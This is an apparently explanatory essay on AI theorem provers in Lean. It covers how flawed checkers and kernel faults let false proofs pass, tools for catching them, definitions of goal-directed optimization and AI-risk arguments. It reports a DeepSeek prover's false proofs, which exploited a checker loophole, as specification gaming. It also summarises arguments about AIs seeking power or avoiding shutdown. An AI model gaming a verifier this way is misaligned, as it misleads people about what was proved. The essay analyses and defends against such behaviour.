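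Even with a faultless checker, trusting a proof requires assuming that Lean's logic does not contradict itself. For many theorems, that assumption is enough to guarantee that the proved statement is true. Suppose Lean proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but some even number was a counterexample. Lean could confirm the counterexample by trying every pair of smaller primes, so it could prove both the theorem and its negation.

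### Checking the proof

The quickest defence is Lean's command for listing the axioms that a theorem uses. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others on the list need an explanation. Rute pointed out that the command would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs by giving an error that the theorems did not exist, because Lean had never recorded them.

A stronger method is to check the finished proof again outside the session that produced it. SafeVerify and Comparator do this by comparing the submitted file with a trusted file that contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. They check that the submission proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. The comparison is needed because a file can contain a valid proof of something else under the right name. Comparator, which comes from the organisation that develops Lean, can also check the proof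 with a second kernel such as nanoda.

No single check would have been enough for all the cases above.

| Case | Where the fault was | What missed it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 124 | In the 1997 wording, if it was a mistake | All software checks | A reader who knows the 1996 paper |
| DeepSeek's false proofs | Lean's front end | Compiling the file; replaying only the recorded theorems | Listing the axioms |
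| Kernel fault of 22 July | Lean's kernel | The kernel, if a malicious program runs alongside it | Comparator |
| False Collatz disproof | Lean's kernel and an old version of nanoda | Comparator without a second kernel; the old nanoda | A current version of nanoda |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the DeepSeek fault among those that Comparator does not address. Rute's explanation suggests that it does, because a tool that compares a submission with a reference should detect that the theorem is missing.

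The Collatz case also shows that a second kernel helps only if it is independent. Lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda's developer had written that part separately and included the check that the other two kernels lacked.

### Checking the statement

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem. Epoch AI assembled 68 Erdős conjectures as a test for AI models and took 50 of the formal statements from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. A model succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation and Comparator accepts the proof.

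A reviewer of a Lean proof has to understand only the final statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually a small part of the file. In November 2026 a critic objected to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, because one of the properties defined in it was trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers that this does not matter, because if a sound kernel accepts a proof of the final theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms used, however odd the intermediate definitions look.

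Language models can help with this review but cannot yet replace it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked two models to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, about three false alarms for every real error. Both models were especially bad at recognising mistranslated goals and assumptions, which are among the errors that most need a reader who understands the mathematics.

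Some precautions take almost no effort. By default, Lean may treat a mistyped name as a new variable, which changes the theorem without producing an error. Turning this feature off exposes the mistake immediately. Benchmark authors can also declare an unproved theorem with a command that keeps it out of Lean's list of known facts, so that a prover cannot prove the theorem by citing it. *ProofGate*, a package for auditing published proofs, searches for banned tactics and tries to find a counterexample to each statement, among other automatic tests.

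### Does strong search find every loophole?

DeepSeek's false proofs fit what AI safety researchers call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal criterion for success without doing what the designers wanted. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argues that the problem is general, because most recent provers learn directly from a proof checker's verdicts and a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, writing that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

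The DeepSeek case supports the weaker claim that training can reinforce a loophole nobody has pointed out to the model. The larger DeepSeek model was trained with the same kind of reward, but its proofs did not show the suspicious technique. A model may never find a particular loophole, or it may get enough reward from real proofs that the loophole adds little.

The other cases are weaker evidence about provers. Aristotle proved the statement it received. OpenAI's systems found the September kernel faults during tests designed to find them, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. These results show that AI models are good at finding faults in a checker when asked to, but not that a model trying to prove a theorem would use one. A model with this ability is, however, more likely to come across such a fault.

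The only harm in each case was a file presented as proving more than it did. People inspecting the files found the problem in the DeepSeek proofs within a day of the first discussion, and in the Collatz disproof within three days of publication. But these are only the failures that someone noticed. A slightly weakened statement in a collection of 5,000 problems may go unnoticed for years, because it doesn't attract experts immediately the way a disproof of the Collatz conjecture does.

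The confinement to a file also depends on how people run Lean. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and only such programs could reach the July kernel faults. Comparator reduces this danger by separating the final check from the submitted code. During training, when a prover may submit millions of attempts, that separation takes extra time. GasStationManager still recommends using the safest available checker from the start, since a prover that has learned from false proofs may need expensive retraining.

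## Do these provers meet definitions of goal-directed optimization?

Whether AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover are goal-directed depends on the definition and on how much of the system one examines. The frozen policy is the trained network with fixed weights, which proposes a tactic or writes a proof. The policy with search adds the program that runs those proposals in Lean and decides what to try next. In Seed-Prover, that program collects lemmas and sends failed proofs back for revision. The training loop adds the program that updates the network's weights.

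AlphaProof and Aristotle ran all of this at once at the IMO, because they kept training while they worked on a problem.

### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) treats optimization as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline probability for each outcome in the absence of optimization. The result is

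optimization power = log₂(1/p) bits

where p is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. A one-in-two outcome scores one bit, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

For a prover, the simplest ranking has two levels: proofs that Lean accepts, and everything else. Without revising its attempts, Seed-Prover proved problem 2 of the 2022 IMO only when ByteDance allowed up to 8,192 independent attempts. If one attempt in 8,192 succeeds, p is 1/8,192 and the accepted proof represents log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits of optimization.

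This figure is rough because ByteDance reported the size of the budget but not the number of successes. Even if exactly one of the 8,192 attempts succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 320,000, or from 10.5 to 18 bits. The figure is a whole number only because researchers tend to choose budgets that are powers of two.

The baseline matters even more. The calculation compares the result with the model's own single attempts, so the 13 bits measure only what repeated attempts and checking add to the frozen policy. A baseline of random typing would give a far higher figure. On a keyboard with 64 symbols, each character is worth 6 bits, so typing one particular 100-character proof by chance would be a 600-bit event. The true figure would be lower because many different strings are valid proofs, but most of the bits would come from training.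 Yudkowsky similarly observes that people give little credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

One commenter on the post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. A prover that succeeds on its first attempt gets the same score as one that needs thousands. The difference can be estimated for Seed-Prover, which proved the same problem with revision on the light budget, which allows 64 to 256 proofs. Picking the best of 64 independent attempts accounts for about 6 bits, and the best of 256 for about 8, so the other 5 to 7 bits would come from revision.

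Calling a process an optimizer is useful when an observer can predict its result but not its steps. A high score alone does not justify the label. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads, which nobody needs to describe as wanting to land heads. Provers fit the criterion well. AlphaProof's record made it reasonable to expect a proof of some kind, but nobody would have predicted that it would open one with induction on the number 12. A simpler description, that the program outputs only what Lean accepts, explains why its proofs are correct but not why it finds any.

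### Search with an explicit objective

The measure in bits applies to results, whatever produced them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

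"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of a non-optimizer. The cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and chose this one. Behaviour is a poor guide to whether something is an optimizer, because anything can count as maximising some objective, even if that objective is just to behave like a bottle cap.

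AlphaProof with its search clearly meets the definition. It searches through sequences of tactics, and its code contains the objective, a penalty of one for each tactic on the longest branch. Aristotle meets it too. It searches for a proof that closes every goal in a Lean file, then looks for a simpler version. *Aristotle* reports that, on problem 5 of the 2025 IMO, the system first proved one lemma with calculus and later replaced this with a more direct proof.

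Seed-Prover is a less certain case. It goes through many complete draft proofs and keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts, which looks like a search. But no formula ranks the drafts, and the language model decides how to revise them. The heavy budget explicitly scores lemmas, but by how useful they are likely to be, not by how close the theorem is to being proved. The only explicit objective for the theorem itself is Lean's verdict, so whether Seed-Prover meets the definitions depends on whether "the system" includes Lean. Including it seems reasonable, since Seed-Prover cannot work in its usual way without Lean's feedback.

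The training loop is also an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which includes learning algorithms because they search through possible network weights. In a system like Reap, however, training reduces a loss that does not measure whether a theorem is proved. Proving affects training through Lean, which determines which proofs become training examples.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned that training might produce a network that runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. Programmers wrote AlphaProof's tree search, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. It is closer to TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in tree search, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as an optimizer by design. The frozen policy would be a mesa-optimizer only if it had also learned to search.

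### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, receives feedback on it and tries another, and only the final choice matters. In control, a process takes a single path through the world, so every step matters. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it cannot try several flights and keep the best one. It may steer by fixed formulas without searching through alternatives.

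A chess program combines control and selection. It controls the course of one game, since it cannot take back a move, but it uses selection to choose each move. Provers are closer to pure selection because they can return to any earlier proof state, a failed tactic does no damage, and only the finished proof matters.

Demski points out that a controller that contains a search usually searches in a model of the world, so the model's accuracy limits the search. Provers largely avoid this problem because they run candidate tactics in Lean, the same program that checks the final proof. Their value estimates for unfinished proofs can still be wrong, but they don't have to predict what a tactic does because Lean computes it.

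The selection involves some control. Examining a proof state uses computing, so it matters which one the program examines next. *Aristotle* bases its formula for this choice partly on work about the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Demski classes the bandit problem as control because the gambler keeps the winnings or losses from every pull, whereas a bad choice in proof search only wastes time.

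The frozen policy behaves more like a controller. A model that writes a whole proof without feedback has to get every line right in one pass. Seed-Prover writes its first draft this way, and the program then selects among drafts and lemmas. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, shifts some of the control to the model, which decides how to use at most 28 tool calls per attempt.

The distinction between selection and control also affects how optimization is measured in bits. In selection, the candidates and the scoring rule are explicit, so one can compare the result with a randomly chosen candidate, whereas measuring control requires imagining the paths that the system did not take. Proof search therefore suits Yudkowsky's measure, although the Seed-Prover example shows that the number of bits still depends heavily on the baseline.

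### Six traits of agency

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) criticises Hubinger and colleagues' definition on other grounds. Ngo argues that it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and that the definition groups gradient descent, which improves a network through small local changes, with a person making plans. He instead describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits, each a matter of degree.

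| Trait | Meaning | In the provers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | No sign of it in AlphaProof, whose network receives only the proof state; the others' tasks do not require it |
| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | Strong, but limited to tactics, lemmas and proofs |
| Consequentialism | Choosing a plan for the value of its outcomes | Explicit in AlphaProof and Aristotle, which score proof states; less explicit in Seed-Prover |
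| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | Very low; nothing beyond the current theorem affects the score |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the single plan judged best | Mixed; every part works on the same theorem, but often on several plans at once |
| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | Strong within a problem; all three abandon or revise failed approaches |

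According to Ngo, a calculator probably has none of the traits, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion. AlphaProof works rather like the navigator, since it estimates the remaining distance to a finished proof and changes route when the estimate gets worse. Unlike the navigator, it has no map and has to discover routes as it searches.

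Aristotle closely resembles another of Ngo's examples, a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "solve subproblem 1, then subproblem 2". Ngo gives this as a case of restricted planning. Aristotle's lists of lemmas have the same form. The restriction still allows very elaborate plans, but all of them are plans for a proof.

Ngo allows the traits to be spread over a group of systems, so Aristotle's flexibility counts even though it comes partly from a program outside its network. A frozen policy on its own would score lower, especially on flexibility, because it cannot detect that a step has failed. The training loop is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it would also score low because it changes the weights a little at a time and does not compare long plans.

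Under this approach, the provers are strong on planning and flexibility and very weak on self-awareness and scale. The approach sets no threshold at which a combination of these traits makes a system an agent, and Ngo presents the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition. The list is still useful for identifying what a system that searches for proofs lacks.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

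*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Experiments can test this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with a probability of

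0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, with a probability of 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this. If it starts going left, its choice depends on what the choice leads to, and it counts as an agent.

In a further experiment, the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's final position to distinguish ends from means. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

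A change in Lean can serve as a test for provers. In version 4.9.0, a certain combination of steps made some unfinished proofs pass DeepSeek's check, but in later versions it does not. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's frozen policy cannot detect the change by itself and would presumably keep writing those steps. If DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning with a newer version of Lean, the steps would stop earning rewards and the model would learn to write something else.

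Kenton and colleagues also conclude that, in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy usually is not. They distinguish a thermostat from its designers in the same way. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

Adding a search changes the answer, because the policy with search can adapt to a moderate change, unlike the thermostat. Suppose a new version of Lean made one of the tactics AlphaProof uses most often fail. AlphaProof runs every candidate tactic before building on it, so it would drop the failing one and continue with others, within a single problem and without any training. The policy would still propose the failing tactic, though, and the search would probably fail if Lean renamed every tactic.

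Kenton and colleagues' verdict on frozen policies is doubtful for provers like Seed-Prover, whose network can read Lean's error messages and so respond to a change even though its weights are fixed. Arguably the policy has not changed, because the network would always have given this response to this input, but the same is true of a person who reads that a road is closed and takes another route. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them in words about a change, and a language model can be told in the same way.

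The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. In another of their examples, one component of a learning system chooses actions and another predicts the reward. A detailed diagram of the system contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser diagram contains only one. A similar analysis of AlphaProof's training could identify the policy and the value estimate as separate agents, or the whole prover as a single agent.

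### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for the same system. Researchers using the method have to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". If they describe the mouse without those labels, the method no longer finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

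MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

- π is the system's actual policy, and U is the utility function that represents the suspected goal.
- D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions.
- π\* is a model of a system that pursues U with a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over all possible levels of success, so a system does not have to be good at pursuing its goal.
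- E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best model π\*. The model's average log probability, using natural logarithms, is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1.

A similar calculation shows what search adds to a policy. Suppose a proof state has eight candidate tactics, only one of which leads to a proof. The frozen policy chooses that tactic with probability 1/2 and each of the other seven with probability 1/14. The scores below take an accepted proof as the goal and use base-2 logarithms.

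| System | Chance of choosing the right tactic | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/8 | 0 |
| Frozen policy | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Policy with search, which tries candidates in Lean until one works | 1 | 3 |

The search raises the score from 0.60 bits to the maximum of 3 without changing the network. If four of the eight tactics led to a proof, the score with search would be 1 bit, because half of random choices would also succeed. MacDermott and colleagues observed the same effect in a small grid world, where the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they widened the target from one square to four. For the same reason, a proof of a hard theorem is better evidence of goal-directedness than a proof of an easy one.

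The choice of goal also matters. A program that always writes the same text gets the maximum score for the goal of writing that text, so scoring a language model on its own output would tell us little. Lean's acceptance of the proof is a better goal for scoring a prover, because the prover can influence it but does not directly control it. Seed-Geometry's network never receives the statement to be proved, so knowing the statement cannot help predict the network's suggestions for a given diagram.

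Even with a sensible goal, MEG cannot always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. A tactic affects the final proof only through the proof states it leads to, so a prover will score at least as high for reaching certain proof states as for having its theorem accepted. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the cheese is better suited to this question because it breaks the link between means and end.

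MEG would be difficult to calculate for a real prover. The method requires a finite number of options, and a tactic can be almost any piece of text. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is possible in Lean, but the calculation may be impractical for large systems. Applying it to the training loop would be even harder, since AlphaProof's network alone has 3 billion parameters to treat as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small grid worlds.

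### Search learned inside the network

A network could also learn to search internally. This would matter most for the frozen policy, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition otherwise excludes. Researchers have found evidence of something like internal search in game-playing networks.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program modelled on AlphaZero, without its tree search. In certain positions, changing the network's internal activity at the squares of its best future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. The researchers also trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where the network had found a single best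 line.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it could do so by working out one promising line without comparing it with others. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search among several possibilities and an objective for choosing between them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to demonstrating a search. It studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan. The team used probes to read the routes the agent represented internally for itself and the boxes, and found that these plans developed over several steps of computation. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The process resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes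 and backwards from the targets at the same time. The agent also performed better with extra time to compute before moving.

In an experiment, Reap solved almost as many problems without its value estimates, which indicates that its policy is very good at choosing tactics. That could be because the network looks ahead, or because it recognises patterns from earlier proofs. No comparable study of AlphaProof, Aristotle or Seed-Prover seems to have appeared. AlphaProof's network does predict how many tactics remain, so it has some information about the rest of the proof, but it could make that prediction without knowing which tactics will complete the proof.

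Researchers could test this by adapting the chess experiments. They could train a probe to predict the tactics a prover will use several steps later, then change the internal activity the probe relies on and see whether the next tactic changes. Reap would be a suitable prover to start with because it is open.

Learned search could also occur in the reasoning that Aristotle's and Seed-Prover's models write out before they produce Lean code. A model that describes one approach, finds a flaw in it and tries another is searching through plans in text. Nobody programmed the individual steps, and the objective may appear only in words. This might satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition more easily than anything inside a single pass through the network. However, the written reasoning may not match the computation that determines the answer, so as well as reading it, one would have to change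 the text and check that the proof changes with it.

### Verdicts by definition and system

In the table, "disputed" means the answer depends on how one interprets the definition or where one draws the boundary of the system. "Unknown" means the answer would require evidence that nobody seems to have published. The training loop is the process that produces each prover's network.

| Definition | Frozen policy | AlphaProof with search | Aristotle with search | Seed-Prover with revision | Training loop |
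|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: hits a small target, measured in bits | Zero compared with its own attempts; high compared with random text | Yes; amount unknown | Yes; amount unknown | Yes; roughly 13 bits on one problem | Yes; amount unknown |
| Hubinger and colleagues: searches using an explicit objective | Unknown; depends on whether it has learned to search | Yes | Yes | Disputed; yes if Lean is part of the system | Yes |
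| Demski: selection or control | Mostly control | Selection, with some control over what to examine next | Selection, with some control over what to examine next | Selection among drafts, control within each | Selection |
| Ngo: six traits, each a matter of degree | Low on most | High on planning and flexibility, very low on scale | High on planning and flexibility, very low on scale | High on planning and flexibility, very low on scale | Low on most |
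| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had different effects | Usually no; disputed for language models | Yes, for moderate changes; disputed, since it depends on the variables chosen | Yes, for moderate changes; disputed for the same reason | Disputed; yes if reading Lean's errors counts as learning of the change | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal helps to predict its choices | Probably some; not measured | Probably more than the frozen policy; not measured | Probably more than the frozen policy; not measured | Probably more than the frozen policy; not measured | Unknown; impractical to calculate |

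## Does searching for proofs carry the risks attributed to goal-directed AI?

A prover can fit a definition of goal-directed optimization and still be as harmless as a chess program. AI safety researchers worry about goal-directed AI because a system that pursues a goal well enough might achieve it in a harmful way, gather resources, or stop people from switching it off. Most of their arguments predate AlphaProof, and the newer ones tend to use chess as the example. Some of these arguments' assumptions fail inside Lean but hold for the language-model agents that have largely replaced tactic search.

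### The case for concern

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether developers could avoid danger by building tools instead of agents. Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer worked out in advance. With more advanced methods, the programmer may write only a formal criterion for success and let the program search for something that satisfies it. AlphaProof fits this description closely. Bostrom considered the search methods of his time harmless, and expected danger only when the methods became extremely powerful and general.

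At that point, a search might find a solution that satisfies the criterion in a way nobody wanted. Letting the AI only report its answers doesn't remove this danger, since people may carry out a plan without seeing what is wrong with it. The search might also do harm while it is running. A sophisticated program would plan its own search, and it could improve its chance of success by first acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes this second warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and considered it mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents.

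In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a language model that has no wants or memory and can think for only about ten seconds at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

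The user in the story reads the script and doesn't run it, but Veedrac argues that running it could have started a growing swarm of programs that no longer had the model's limits. The model produced the script because it was a good answer to the question, not because it had a goal of becoming an agent. On this view, the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, and agents matter because they are an effective way to get things done.

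A commenter on the post rejected this separation between finding a plan and acting on it, arguing that anyone who carries out a plan has to keep thinking along the way. AlphaProof is evidence for this, since it chooses each tactic based on what Lean returned for earlier ones.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things. The book's *Resources for Chapter 3* counts an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards a certain outcome and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's example of the chess program Stockfish, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as wanting to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

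Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, starts with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F but cannot learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. A digger wasp is a step up. She drags a cricket to her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp began the routine again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. A wasp from another colony changed her behaviour after two or three repetitions. AlphaProof's search resembles the second wasp, because it lowers its estimate of a branch that keeps giving poor results and tries another.

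The same text warns against confusing what a program does with what its engineers want. Deep Blue's engineers wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and become famous, but fame played no part in Deep Blue's search, which only steered the chessboard. By the same reasoning, AlphaProof steered proof states, and the wish for a medal was DeepMind's. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about future systems that could steer the wider world as effectively as Stockfish steers a game. They do not claim that a program like Deep Blue or AlphaProof is dangerous.

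The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow objects to describing computers in terms of goals in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). Fortnow argues that computers follow instructions, and that behaviour that looks goal-oriented is a property of their training, not evidence of independent agency. Commenters replied that brains may also be computing, and that simple instructions at one level don't rule out goals at a higher one. This disagreement matters little for provers, because both sides accept that a program can steer towards a result, and the risk depends on what the program can affect.

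Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that training a system to achieve X can make it want other things that merely went along with X. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. A prover's network could likewise have learned to aim at something that only coincided with acceptance by Lean. In AlphaProof this would have little effect, because the network's output goes through the search and the kernel checks the resulting proof. Such an aim could still make the prover fail more often or favour one correct proof over another.

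### Bounded services and missing conditions

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, time and resources, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of AI research, where separate services could each solve certain kinds of problem and human researchers would use the results to build something new. Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, but hopes that by then superintelligent services will help people defend themselves.

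AlphaProof is close to a textbook case of such a service. It receives one statement and a search budget, and stops when it finds a proof or the budget runs out. Mathematicians decide what to do with the result.

Branwen doubts that people will be content with services, because an agent that can act is worth more to its owner than a tool that gives advice, and human approval slows everything down. If human checks take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast. Branwen also argues that agents think better, because they can choose what to compute, look up and practise on. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

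The history of provers supports the second argument. Reap solved many more problems after learning from its own searches, and Seed-Prover 1.5 became far more efficient than its predecessor after ByteDance let the model decide when to call Lean. But choosing which branch to search, which counts as an action in Branwen's sense, affects nobody. A prover can become much more of an agent by making such choices without gaining any influence outside the computation. Lean also removes one source of pressure for autonomy, since it checks proofs without making a person wait.

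Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out three properties that a system would need to be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It must have advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It must plan agentically, making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents what it could gain by acquiring power over people. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training gives it credit for results.

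| Condition | AlphaProof | A proving agent built on a general language model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | In contest mathematics, which brings little power | In research mathematics, and increasingly in other fields |
| Agentic planning | Only over proof states | Over anything its tools can reach |
| Strategic awareness | No sign of it | The model has read a great deal about people and computers; whether it draws on this while proving is unknown |
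| Goal beyond the episode | Nothing in training rewards one | Depends on how its developer trained it |

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but no lasting goals and very few affordances. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

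AlphaProof is not a Scientist AI, because it learned from rewards and searches for a particular result. Asked about an open conjecture, a Scientist AI would estimate how likely it is to be true, while AlphaProof would produce a proof, a disproof or nothing. Both designs aim at safety, but Bengio and colleagues' system would know about the world without having a goal in it, while AlphaProof has a goal but both its goal and its search concern only Lean.

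### What the search ranges over

AlphaProof's network takes proof states as input, its actions are tactics, and its score counts tactics. No fact about DeepMind's staff or computers could change the score of any branch. A stronger AlphaProof would find shorter proofs and prove harder theorems, but it would be no closer to a plan for acquiring computers, because its search cannot compare such plans.

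A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* gives a simpler example, the Newton–Raphson method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving an estimate. However well a program does this, the result is a number. The commenter also argues that optimizing a baseball for speed would end the world if taken far enough, because a fast enough baseball affects much more than the game. Making a proof as short as possible has no comparable side effects.

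Bostrom gives an example of how a search in a narrow domain can reach beyond it. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor it normally needs. The winning design, which looked as if it could not work, used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The algorithm was searching through circuit designs, but it tested them on a physical board, so anything that could reach the board could affect the result.

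Lean also runs on physical machines, and a tactic is text that a real program has to process, so a search could stumble on text that makes the program misbehave. The result would depend on what the search is rewarded for. The oscillator test rewarded a regular signal, and the radio delivered one. A prover is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof, so a search that made Lean misbehave would probably end in a false proof, like those DeepSeek's model wrote. A false proof can mislead its readers, but it doesn't give the prover control of the computer.

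The other provers contain much more information than AlphaProof about the world outside Lean. Aristotle and Seed-Prover are built on language models, which were trained on text about people, companies and AI systems. Rewarding them for accepted proofs leaves that information in place, although it does not encourage them to use it. So AlphaProof's search has no model of people or of itself, but the same cannot be said of every network that writes Lean.

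### Lemmas, options and computing power

A lemma is an instrumental goal, something worth achieving because it helps achieve something else. Aristotle defined the set of primes in problem 3 of the 2025 IMO because it helped prove the theorem. Safety researchers worry about instrumental goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown. They use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of different final goals to lead to the same instrumental goals.

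Turner, Smith and colleagues formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a system can go left, where one outcome is available, or right, where it can choose between two. A reward function can assign three different values to these outcomes in six ways. The best outcome is on the right in four of the six, so most reward functions favour going right. Shutdown resembles the left branch because it leaves only one outcome. The paper proves more generally that, in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

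This result is weak evidence about AlphaProof's behaviour inside Lean. The theorem concerns what most reward functions favour, but AlphaProof has one particular reward function, under which finishing as soon as possible is best. A completed proof has no goals left and offers no further choices, so AlphaProof is rewarded for reaching the kind of state that an agent with a typical reward function in the theorem would avoid.

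Keeping options open is also valuable mainly when a choice is hard to undo. A tree search can undo any tactic, losing only the computation it has already used.

AlphaProof solved more problems with larger computing budgets, so a prover that could obtain processors would have a use for them, as Bostrom's argument predicts. AlphaProof has no tactic for obtaining them. During training, it could have gotten a larger budget for a problem by failing, because the matchmaker raised the budget after each failure. But training reinforced only tactics from finished proofs, so the network would have learned nothing from a deliberate failure.

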